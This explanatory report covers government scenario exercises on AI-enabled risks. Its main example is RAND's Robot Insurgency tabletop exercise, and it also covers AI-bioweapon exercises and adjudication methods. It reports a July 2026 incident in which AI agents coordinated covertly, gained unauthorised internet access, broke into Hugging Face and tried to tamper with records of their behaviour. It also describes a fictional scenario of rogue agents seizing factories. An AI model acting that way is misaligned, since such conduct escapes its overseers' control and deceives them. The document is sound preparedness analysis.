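# Government scenario exercises for AI-enabled risks, from biological threats to recursive self-improvement

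## What is a government scenario exercise, and why hold one about AI?

A government scenario exercise is a structured session in which officials work through a fictional but plausible emergency. In one series that began in spring 2025, groups of current and former American officials and policy analysts met as a mock National Security Council. They were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision, had carried out the attack on their own and were taking control of factories.

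RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, ran this session four times with different players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is an after-action report, which records what players decided, disagreed on and lacked. Officials are the intended audience, but only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts. The scenario is one of several about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and the total in RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* is now in the hundreds.

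### The forms an exercise can take

Public health has the most settled vocabulary for such sessions. The World Health Organization's *Simulation Exercise Manual* (WHO, 2017) sorts them into four types: tabletop exercises, in which people only talk, and drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, in which they carry out some part of the response. Two related methods, wargames and written scenario planning, come from outside public health.

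| Form | What people do | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss an unfolding emergency with a facilitator; no real forces or systems move | Whether a plan makes sense, who holds which responsibility, which decisions nobody has prepared |
| Drill | Practise a single operation again and again, with the real equipment | Whether staff can carry out one small part of a plan |
| Functional exercise | Respond to a simulated event under time pressure | Whether procedures and units work together |
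| Full-scale exercise | Send out staff, equipment and supplies as in a real event | Whether most of the emergency system works at once, under stress |
| Wargame | Make choices that change what happens next, often on opposing sides | How the moves of rivals interact |
| Written scenario planning | Write or study several accounts of the future | Whether a policy holds up in more than one future |

In most of these forms, the organisers give the players new information, called "injects", such as an intelligence report or a phone call, and watch how they respond.

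According to WHO, the tabletop exercise is the only one of the four types of public health exercise that needs no existing response plan. This matters for AI because the players in the Los Angeles scenario judged that the United States had neither a plan for responding to such an attack nor the means to carry out that plan. WHO advises organisations to start with a tabletop exercise while they write the plan, and to move on to a functional exercise once everyone knows it. An AI tabletop exercise is therefore an early step. It can show that officials would want to shut down infected machines, but not that a shutdown order would work. Testing that requires the more expensive types of exercise, the largest of which WHO's online manual describes as multi-day events with many agencies.

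RAND calls the same sessions both "games" and "exercises", but its designers write both stages of the story beforehand, so they are tabletop exercises with light role-play. In a true wargame, the story can change with the players' moves, so a player who threatens China might see China respond. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, ask governments to run wargames on runaway AI progress. They list the proposal among ways to reduce the risk of conflict between countries. Wargames suit that purpose because the risk depends on how rivals react to each other.

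Written scenarios require no meeting. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures with year-by-year storylines, ranging from a new stall in AI progress to explosive acceleration. Policymakers can test a proposed policy against each one. Centre for Future Generations staff acknowledge, citing a literature review, that foresight work on technology policy still has no standard framework. Some events combine writing and discussion. In spring 2025, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full day of scenario work with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, which reported on it in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

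### The risks that the exercises rehearse

An AI-enabled biological threat arises when people use AI to design, make or spread a pathogen, whether they release it deliberately or by accident. The concern is uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models would provide such help. A group of scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, went further in a statement cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), warning that progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that misuse requires. In the exercise that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues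 (2026) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

In an AI cyberattack, AI does some or all of the work of finding weaknesses in computer systems and breaking in. This risk is better documented. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses that misuse incidents are numerous and increasing rapidly, with strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud.

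Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop them. Chan and colleagues point to a limited precedent from July 2026. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of its agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their behaviour. Exercises consider a worse case, in which such agents spread beyond their makers' computers and persist. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* compares such exercises, drawing on 26 sessions that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026.

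Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement is the broader term. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) also applies it to cases where AI only speeds progress up by some multiple, or where the gains quickly fizzle out.

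Which of these happens depends on the balance between two effects. Better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, but each further advance becomes harder to find. Economists express this balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI does all of the research, progress fades when *r* is below 1, continues at a constant rate when *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all of the research, those values held and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's advance at today's pace would take about five weeks. This is far from certain, because the data are limited and the model is simplified. Progress might also be held back by a shortage of computing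 power for experiments, a shortage of training data or the months that a large training run takes. Automation is already well under way, though. Anthropic reports that its AI systems did 1% of the company's research work with people supervising only in broad terms in March 2026, and 26% by August.

Unlike the other risks, recursive self-improvement may not produce an emergency for an exercise to simulate. Nobody dies when a company's research speeds up, and outsiders may not notice. Officials can instead rehearse deciding how to respond once they learn of the speedup, when the other dangers may arrive years earlier than they had assumed.

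A ministry preparing for floods or influenza can study past ones. Full-strength recursive self-improvement has no precedent, and loss of control has only small ones. AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks have closer precedents because outbreaks and computer intrusions have long histories. An official who has managed a pandemic, for example, already knows much of what responding to an AI-designed virus would require.

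Governments also depend on companies to an unusual degree. Most developers of large AI models are not government bodies (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*). Companies use new systems internally before anyone else sees them, so much of the evidence that a crisis had begun would be inside a firm. The players in the Los Angeles scenario wanted experts who could analyze a rogue agent within days, and noted that most such people work in the private sector.

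Speed is another difference, and it varies by field. AI may accelerate both attack and defence in computer networks, but in biology defence may not speed up as much, because a virus copies and spreads itself while people must manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Some of the harm might also be permanent. Chan and colleagues include human extinction as the most extreme possible outcome of loss of control. However, the more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* disagree about how severe the risks may become and how fast capabilities will improve.

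The lack of precedent is the best reason to hold an exercise about AI and also the main reason to be careful with its results. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors in a problem matter or how they relate, because the players' decisions and arguments help to reveal those factors. But the people who write the scenario don't know these things either, so they have to invent how the rogue agents behave, and the players then respond to what they invented.

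### Four purposes

People hold exercises to predict events, find gaps, train staff or persuade someone. A single exercise may serve several of these purposes, but success at one is not evidence of success at another.

Girven gives the goal of RAND's exercise series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the Centre for Future Generations likewise says that its written futures are not forecasts. Both are right, because a scenario's designers choose its events. If they decide that AI agents escape, the exercise provides no evidence about how likely an escape is. An exercise might still predict how officials would behave or what would go wrong in their response. Such predictions can be checked only against real events, and the pandemic exercises that governments held before COVID-19 offer the most material for doing so.

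After-action reports mainly describe the gaps that an exercise exposed. WHO says exercises can reveal weak plans, missing resources and unclear chains of command. During the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak, health authorities used exercises to test whether countries that the disease had not reached could manage an imported case. In all four runs of the Los Angeles scenario, players wanted to shut down machines that the attack might have infected, but doubted that the government could do so. Such reports are good evidence of what informed people noticed under mild pressure, but they reveal little about gaps that nobody noticed. Finding out whether anyone later closed the gaps requires looking at what governments did afterwards.

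Exercises can also serve as training, since they let people practise their roles where mistakes do no harm. But WHO insists that staff should learn their tasks beforehand and that the exercise should test procedures, not individuals. RAND's sessions last two hours and require no preparation. Players may well leave with a better understanding of the problem, but an after-action report that lists their recommendations does not measure what they learned. Evidence of that can come from studies that compare participants before and after an exercise, or from how well rehearsed organisations perform in a real emergency.

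Organisers mention persuasion less readily than any other purpose of exercises, though WHO openly counts enthusiasm and public trust among the benefits. CIGI's report on the Canadian scenario day ends by calling on governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. AI companies also run exercises, and one focus of their scenarios is how to educate Congress after a major incident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays reporting by Axios. Rivals can also use exercises to persuade each other. The workshop that Shoker and colleagues recorded included tabletop exercises in a list of confidence-building measures, the kind of steps Cold War governments used to reduce mistrust. None of this is improper, but an official who leaves an exercise alarmed may mistake a vivid scenario for a probable one. The evidence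 on persuasion is the public record of which governments held exercises and what they changed afterwards.

### Rehearsing, legislating and reacting

Exercises take time from senior people and produce plans for events that may never occur. A government could instead wait to see what AI does and respond to that. The value of these exercises depends on whether rehearsing works better than waiting, a question people often confuse by treating every kind of early action as the same.

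Legislating in advance means setting binding rules for companies or agencies before harm occurs. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to provide standardised reports on automated AI research. Rehearsing and planning in advance prepares the response without changing the law. It typically produces a playbook, a plan for who does what in a given kind of crisis. Reactive policymaking means making rules and plans only after an event has shown the need for them.

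Smith and colleagues doubt that the United States will deal with AGI mainly by legislating in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody can specify what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through crises, and they defend rehearsal because it lets a government that is going to react anyway do so with a plan and the right equipment. On this view, a government that has rehearsed should be compared with one that reacts without rehearsal. Chan and colleagues go further, arguing that governments must prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outrun normal policymaking.

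Much of the disagreement is about how much time the first serious event would leave to respond. If AI causes harm in small, survivable incidents, lawmakers who wait will better understand what they are regulating, but they will lose the chance to act if the first serious incident is irreversible. Exercises cannot settle this because their designers choose how fast events unfold.

Some measures avoid the choice. A conditional rule is agreed in advance but takes effect only if a stated threshold is crossed. For example, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* contains a proposal for emergency spending powers that would activate once job losses from AI reached a set level. A no-regret measure helps whatever the cause turns out to be. Players in the Los Angeles scenario could not tell whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI had attacked them.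 They agreed that stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure would be worth having in every case, though they did not have to find the money for them.

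## How is an AI crisis exercise built and run?

The Los Angeles scenario, which RAND calls Robot Insurgency, follows the "Day After" format that RAND developed in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. A group advises a leader through a crisis that unfolds in stages, then looks back at what should have been prepared. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the original project, which RAND carried out for the US Air Force. The project's 239 participants, mostly from Washington's defence community, each worked through at least one of four fictional nuclear crises.

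Groups of six to 12 people considered three dates. On "the day of", a country's nuclear status changed, for example because Moscow lost control of part of its arsenal. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The groups then went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and discussed which policies would have made the crisis less likely or less harmful. At each step they wrote a memo to the president.

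Millot and his co-authors had considered simpler methods. A literature review would have covered only the few policy staff who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They rejected a questionnaire partly because percentages would look more precise than a hand-picked sample could justify. They also rejected a game between two teams, one playing the United States and the other a new nuclear power, because each game might have taken a different course, leaving nothing to compare, and running it would have distracted the researchers from watching the players.

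RAND used the format for cyberattacks in 1995. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports on six runs of a fictional conflict with Iran. The AI version runs on a platform RAND calls Infinite Potential. By October 2025, according to Girven, it had hosted 52 sessions totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that averages about 13 to 14 players per session.

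### Before the players arrive

The designers start with what they want to learn. Smith and colleagues list three questions for the whole series: which issues players struggle to make sense of and what information would help, what players wish the government could do, and which playbooks need to be written. A team that looks for missing capabilities will usually find some, so a long list of gaps is weak evidence that a government is unusually unprepared.

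The designers next choose a scenario, which has to be both an acute crisis for American security or the economy and a plausible step towards much more powerful AI. For Robot Insurgency, they combined a huge AI-enabled cyberattack with a loss of control, because a rogue AI agent would at first have to act through computer networks. They gave more weight to loss of control because they thought the possible damage was large enough to justify it, though they acknowledged that nobody knows what form it would take.

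RAND normally sets its stories 12 to 18 months ahead. Players assume that technology, politics and the country's weak points are much as they are today, unless the script specifies a change. This stops them from spending the session inventing a future. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) reports a similar experience from a pilot workshop on governing AI systems, where detailed assumptions cut down unproductive "what if" debates and a story with defined roles led to more specific proposals. This was the organisers' impression, and they did not compare the workshop with one run differently. The near date also means that players respond with the government they have now, so an exercise cannot show whether a planned reform would have helped.

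RAND recruited officials first from offices that work on AI policy, then from agencies whose duties AGI might affect, such as the Treasury and the intelligence services. It then followed up on recommendations from invitees and from its own AI experts. The team wanted a mix of AI specialists and non-specialists, as in a real crisis meeting. However, people who accept such an invitation probably already take AI seriously, and a real meeting would include some who do not.

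Players need no preparation because an expert explains the situation on the day. This makes it easier to recruit busy people and lets RAND repeat a scenario with many different groups. Smith and colleagues wanted a wide range of players because nobody yet knows which kinds of experience matter in an AGI crisis. Larger formats are much harder to repeat. A full-scale wargame can take a year or longer to plan and more than a week to play, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025).

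The drawback of a light format is that players give first reactions, without time to check what the law allows or ask their departments what equipment exists. However, practitioners do not seem to think an exercise must be highly realistic. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites an earlier study, co-written by Epstein, that sought agreement among 16 experts on crisis exercises. They agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a debriefing are important, but did not call realism essential. The study collected professional opinion and did not test which exercises work.

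### Two hours in the room

Between 10 and 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares advice for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate anyone who has held the post. In some other sessions on the platform, RAND assigns no roles and asks people to draw on their own experience.

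In turn 1, an expert briefs the group from fictional intelligence reports and public information, and the players ask questions. They discuss what the crisis means for national security, review courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drafted, and recommend a response to the president. The drafted options save time but may narrow the discussion, since players can find it easier to choose from a list than to think of their own.

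In turn 2, the crisis usually gets worse, though it sometimes moves in an unexpected direction instead. The expert gives another briefing and the group debates again. The facilitator then asks the players to judge their own earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", reasoning backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it or softened its effects. Backcasting is what remains of the "day before" in the nuclear exercises.

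Designers can use the second turn to take away the response officials are most likely to choose, which forces them to consider others. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptation for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 officials at a time played cabinet members. In turn 1, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had funded and publicly backed the model's developer, so ministers could put pressure on the company. In turn 2, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so pressure on one company could no longer solve the problem.

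Throughout the session, a notetaker writes down what players want and also what their discussion implies. If players argue over whether an attack was an accident, for instance, they may need a way to find out, even if nobody asks for one. RAND analysts who watched the session later sort the notes into three groups:

- **Key issues** are the judgements on which the players' advice depended, such as who had carried out the attack.
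- **Capabilities** are things the players wanted the government to be able to do, such as trace an AI agent to its owner.
- **Playbooks** are plans that the players wanted to have ready, such as how to bring other governments together quickly.

The analysts then compare several runs of the same scenario and write the after-action report. Recording the discussion fits long-standing wargaming advice. Stephen Downes-Martin, whose work Epstein summarises, argued that organisers are wrong to treat players' decisions as the main result, because the reasons behind them are worth more. But reasons are harder to record, and when analysts write down a need that players only implied, the finding is partly the analysts' own interpretation.

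### A worked example: Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, making small changes to the story and the suggested courses of action between runs, and published its report in October 2025. The player totals here are sums of the figures Smith and colleagues give for each kind of player.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (top officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
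| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** | **50** |

Of the 17 players with government experience, 11 were in run 4, and the other six were among the 39 players in the other three runs. Smith and colleagues imply that every group included a principal, but their own count shows none in run 3, where nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. A point raised in all four runs came up in the run with most of the officials, but one raised in only one or two runs may have come entirely from analysts. The report rarely identifies the runs, so readers usually can't tell which points these are.

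The scenario begins in late 2025 or early 2026, closer to the present than RAND's usual 12 to 18 months ahead. Besides the deaths in Los Angeles, the players hear of disruption across the United States and similar attacks around the world. They have to decide how to respond without knowing who carried out the attacks. Their options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against a state that might be responsible.

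By turn 2, when the players learn that AI agents were responsible, the agents have spread through networks worldwide and are damaging economies and armed forces. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

### Why everything turned on attribution

In all four runs, the players argued about who was behind the attack, because the answer changed what they wanted to do.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in that response |
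|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, across borders, before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

Smith and colleagues describe these responses as mutually exclusive. The first conflicts most sharply with the other two, because a government cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A coalition against terrorists and a joint lockdown of networks are less obviously incompatible. The most useful thing for officials to establish in the first days would be whether China was involved.

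Waiting for proof is also hard. Players in every run worried that more attacks were coming, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. A government could therefore feel the most pressure to act when it knew least about who was responsible. If it acted against China and the culprit turned out to be a rogue AI, it would have antagonized the partner it needed most.

Players predictably disagreed about the culprit, because the designers had hidden it from them. It is more informative that their competing explanations called for such different responses. Attacks can be hard to attribute without AI too. Players in RAND's 1995 cyber exercises had already concluded that the United States might not know when an attack was under way, who was attacking or how. AI adds a suspect that may answer to no government, and the possibility that no person intended the attack. Players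 in 2025 therefore wanted ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

They also looked for no-regret measures, which RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* lists among its subjects of research. The players found three:

- stronger cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised;
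- plans for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

The label fits some of these better than others. Stronger defences and written plans cost money but do little harm if the danger never comes. But isolating a data centre may cut off hospitals or banks that depend on it, which officials would regret if the data centre turned out to be clean. The players asked for better estimates of the social and economic damage their emergency measures would cause.

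### What the players lacked

The ability to shut down selected machines was one of the most prominent gaps. The players had doubts about a general shutdown, so they asked which systems were most at risk, but they had no good answer. For infrastructure, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, which was no guide to what to unplug first. A targeted shutdown would require the government to know which machines are in use and to work with the companies that make and operate them, some of them abroad. A compromised machine might also fail to respond to an order sent over the network, so some players wanted physical switches built in. In two runs, the idea raised concerns about security and civil rights. The 1995 players had also broadly agreed that shutting down an entire infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that it was possible.

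Players in all four runs wanted to strike back at the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons. To choose between such options, they wanted a way to quickly capture copies of the AI model and study them. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives well enough to communicate with them. The story ended before the agents could respond, so the players could not learn whether any of this would work.

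All four groups asked for backup systems to restart essential services and for a back channel to China, set up in advance, to discuss rogue AI. Players also wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the chaos. In every run, at least some players argued that only AI could defend networks against AI-enabled attacks, so they wanted a plan to continue defensive research during an attack. Others suggested rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

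The two groups that discussed public messaging agreed that it was necessary but disagreed on what to say. Some players thought that civilians might have to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. A playbook would have to specify whether to ask civilians for help before anyone could draft a public announcement.

Players raised secure communications in only one run. They pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised much of the world's telephone and data network. If so, the government could not rely on ordinary channels to coordinate a shutdown, warn the public or contact Beijing. The other groups never mentioned secure communications, though much of what they asked for depended on them. The number of groups that raise a point is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and repeating a scenario is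 useful partly because a later group may notice what earlier ones missed.

RAND planned to run the scenario again with some of these gaps filled, perhaps by letting players attribute the attack quickly or giving them a draft playbook to criticise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe two kinds of policy game: "system exploration", which draws out how experts understand a problem, and "alternative conditions", which compares how people decide in different circumstances. The four runs in 2025 were system exploration, but the new runs could compare conditions. If players with fast attribution made better decisions than players without it, that would be some evidence that the capability is worth buying, which a list of capabilities players wanted cannot provide.

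### Fixed stories and branching ones

Other exercises differ from RAND's, first in whether players can change the story. RAND's script is fixed, so every group faces the same problem and the groups can be compared. A fixed script also suits a platform that RAND uses for many scenarios. Shenk and colleagues report on ten runs of a scenario about an AI-generated virus, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one about a race with China to build AGI.

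Players lose the chance to deal with the consequences of their mistakes. In Robot Insurgency, a group that urged a military move against China in turn 1 would face the same turn 2 as a group that urged patience.

In Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, two teams play countries and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves at once. A "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on earlier ones, determines what research can achieve. Each team also has numerical scores for its budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

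Each game can therefore develop in ways its designers did not plan, which helps players see how one team's choices affect the others. The games also take longer to run. The team spent almost 200 hours on 43 games, or about four and a half hours each, more than twice the length of a RAND session. And when two groups reach different outcomes, it is hard to tell whether they made different decisions or faced different circumstances. A compromise is to write several outcomes in advance, as in a Choose Your Own Adventure book, and let the players' choices determine which one occurs. This keeps the groups more comparable, but the designers have to write every branch and can include only consequences they have thought of.

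### Who decides what happens

Once players can change the story, someone has to decide whether their moves succeed. Wargamers call this adjudication and have argued about how to do it for two centuries. Epstein recounts that early versions of Kriegsspiel, the Prussian wargame, settled moves with tables and dice in the 1820s. By the 1870s, many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Modern handbooks recognise rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules determine the result, and free adjudication, in which experts decide from their own experience. They also recognise semi-rigid adjudication, in which the lead adjudicator can change the result the rules give.

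Rules limit the adjudicator's bias, but they work only for situations their designers foresaw. An adjudicator who relies on judgement can handle surprising ideas, which matters in a crisis without precedent, but also has a great deal of power. Downes-Martin argued that the adjudicator is the dominant player, because everyone else must act within the reality the adjudicator creates.

Epstein tried to measure how much the adjudication method matters, using 378 player actions from nine runs of a game about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. AI judges set a target number for each action, and the roll of a 20-sided die determined whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the rolls the same, changed only how the judges set the target, and had each judge rule on the same actions twice. When the judges started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed on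 the second attempt, compared with 14 to 16% when they set the number freely.

Some difference was to be expected, since a judge with a starting number has less room to vary. The size of the gap means that about one outcome in seven under free judgement depended on which attempt the organisers happened to use. However, the test comes from a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and human experts may be more or less consistent than AI judges. Consistent rulings can also be wrong, since a bad rulebook will produce the same bad answer every time.

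With dice, unlikely events can happen and the facilitator doesn't have to choose the winner. But a lucky roll can change the whole story, and players may then draw a lesson from chance. In Epstein's test, one of the game's published findings was based on only 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often the event behind it occurred. A method called estimative probability uses everyone's judgement instead of one umpire's. Participants estimate the odds separately and reveal their answers at the same time, so nobody can simply follow the most senior person in the room. In small groups, the median estimate becomes the odds, and the organisers record the spread of estimates.

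A Day After exercise needs none of this, because it doesn't have to determine whether a player's move succeeds. Whoever writes turn 2 has the power that Downes-Martin attributed to the umpire. In Robot Insurgency, the writers decided that the agents had spread worldwide before anyone identified them, which largely explains why players thought an effective response might be almost impossible.

### One team or several

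A rival team can look for weaknesses and exploit them, whereas a team playing alone has to imagine what its opponents will do. The Independent's *Wargame simulating Russian attack on Nato suggests Kremlin could 'achieve goals'* describes a wargame that did not involve AI. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst who played the chief of the Russian general staff, said his side knew Germany would hesitate, and that this was enough to win. A German team playing alone might well have discussed the risks of hesitating, but would have found it harder to discover that its opponent was counting on it.

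Rival teams need more players and staff, and their value depends on how well the players understand the side they represent. An American playing a Chinese official may only reproduce what Americans believe about China. A newer approach is to have an AI play the opponent. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame set in the Arctic in which NATO defence attachés played against an AI representing Russia. Afterwards, the attachés and outside experts on Russia assessed whether the AI's behaviour was plausible. Their judgement replaced a comparison with real Russian officials, so an AI that matched their mistaken beliefs about Russia could still have passed.

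A rogue AI is harder to role-play than Russia or China. Specialists have studied Russian and Chinese strategy for decades, but nobody has seen AI agents seize factories around the world. A team playing the agents in Robot Insurgency would have to invent their goals. RAND's designers instead left the agents silent and their motives unknown. This avoids teaching players a false lesson about how such agents think, but the exercise therefore cannot test whether negotiation, deception or a counterattack would stop them.

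## What have exercises on AI-enabled biological threats found?

Exercises about deliberately released diseases are older than those about AI. Dark Winter and Clade X are two American examples from before COVID-19. In exercises that involve AI, players also have to judge how much it contributed to the outbreak, because the answer affects whether a government should try to control AI models, laboratories or people.

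Three exercises provide most of the published findings. *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (FP Analytics, 2024) reports on the earliest, held in February 2024. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, ran a year later. The third is RAND's Viral Uplift.

| | FP Analytics | NTI | RAND, Viral Uplift |
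|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2024 | February 2025 | Report published April 2026 |
| Partner | CEPI, a vaccine coalition, and the Munich Security Conference | Munich Security Conference | None named |
| Players | 24, in one session | 14, in one session | 119, over ten runs |
| Whom they played | Governments, international bodies and industry groups | In the last move, an international commission of inquiry | Advisers to the US president |
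| Source of the virus | A terrorist group | An extremist group | An accident |

### The NTI–Munich exercise, move by move

NTI held its exercise, the fifth in a series on biological threats, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The 14 players came mostly from universities, think tanks and companies. The list of players includes only one with a government post, the director of a German military microbiology institute.

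The scenario begins on 15 July 2026, when an unusual disease appears at the same time in several cities in Ankovia, a fictional country. An enterovirus that normally causes mild illness is paralysing some patients. Thirteen countries have reported almost 55,000 cases and 821 deaths, there is no treatment, and ventilators are running short. Scientists see signs of genetic engineering. The players discussed whether someone had used biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design things such as proteins. They also noted that these tools have few safeguards.

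By the second move, on 12 August, there are about 363,000 cases and 9,700 deaths, and the World Health Organization has declared a pandemic emergency. Investigators have traced the virus to KILL-9, an extremist group with trained microbiologists, apocalyptic aims and a well-stocked rural compound where its members expect to survive. They have also confirmed that the group used design tools. Other people are using AI to speed up work on a vaccine, so the players had to consider AI as both a cause of the crisis and part of the response.

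The third move jumps to 14 August 2027. Vaccination is just starting, more than 850 million people have caught the disease, and 60 million have died. In this move, the players played members of an international commission and judged six ways to stop people misusing design tools.

| Measure | What the players thought |
|---|---|
| Managed access: only verified users can reach the most powerful tools | The most promising; feasible and unlikely to slow research if done well |
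| Incentives, such as grants that require good biosecurity | Useful, especially within countries |
| Screening built into the tools, to catch dangerous designs | Potentially effective, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but perhaps no obstacle to a determined attacker |
| Punishment and sanctions | Sharply divided; perhaps workable only within countries |
| Limits on the data used to train the tools | The least popular; most would reject it or explore it only in narrow cases |

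More than 99.9% of the deaths occur between the second and third moves, during a year that the exercise skips. The players therefore spent their time on what the AI tools had contributed and how to prevent a repeat, so the exercise offers few lessons about running hospitals or sharing out vaccines. The death toll depends on the designers' assumptions, including that nobody had any immunity and no vaccine would arrive for 400 days.

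The verdict on training data deserves less weight than the others. As Severance and colleagues define it, the measure would cover only data that are not yet public or that researchers have yet to produce. Players hardly discussed such data, objecting instead that the data are already in countless public databases. RAND's analysts later came to a different view, recommending in an August report that biological datasets be protected as well as tools, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

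No player in Munich wanted to wait and see. They thought existing arrangements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, lacked the expertise and speed to deal with AI, but most preferred improving them to building new ones. They also wanted an official international forum where governments could compare risks and agree on danger signs that should trigger action. This consensus, like the one among RAND's players, may partly reflect who accepted the invitation.

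The four recommendations are the organisers' own, as Severance and colleagues make clear:

- fund research into safeguards for biological AI tools;
- set up national AI safety institutes that also cover biology;
- share good practice through a global platform;
- use AI to improve disease surveillance, vaccines and intelligence.

For the global platform, they suggest building support for a forum that NTI itself founded, though the players had asked for a more official body.

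### A pandemic that a vaccine ends

FP Analytics, the research division of the company that publishes *Foreign Policy* magazine, had run its simulation alongside the same conference a year earlier. Its partner was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which supports vaccine development. Players worked in pairs, with each pair representing an institution such as the European Union, the World Bank or the government of Kenya.

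In the first move, set in December 2025, a new respiratory virus spreads from Asia to Europe and Africa and kills a fifth of the people it infects. A fictional consortium uses AI to develop a vaccine quickly, while social media campaigns claim that AI can't be trusted. The pairs playing the World Health Organization and a coalition for responsible AI worked together to give the public reliable information. Those playing India and Africa's public health agency were short of vaccines and respirators, and looked for regional manufacturers. The pair playing China complained that other countries had unfairly distrusted Chinese vaccines during COVID-19.

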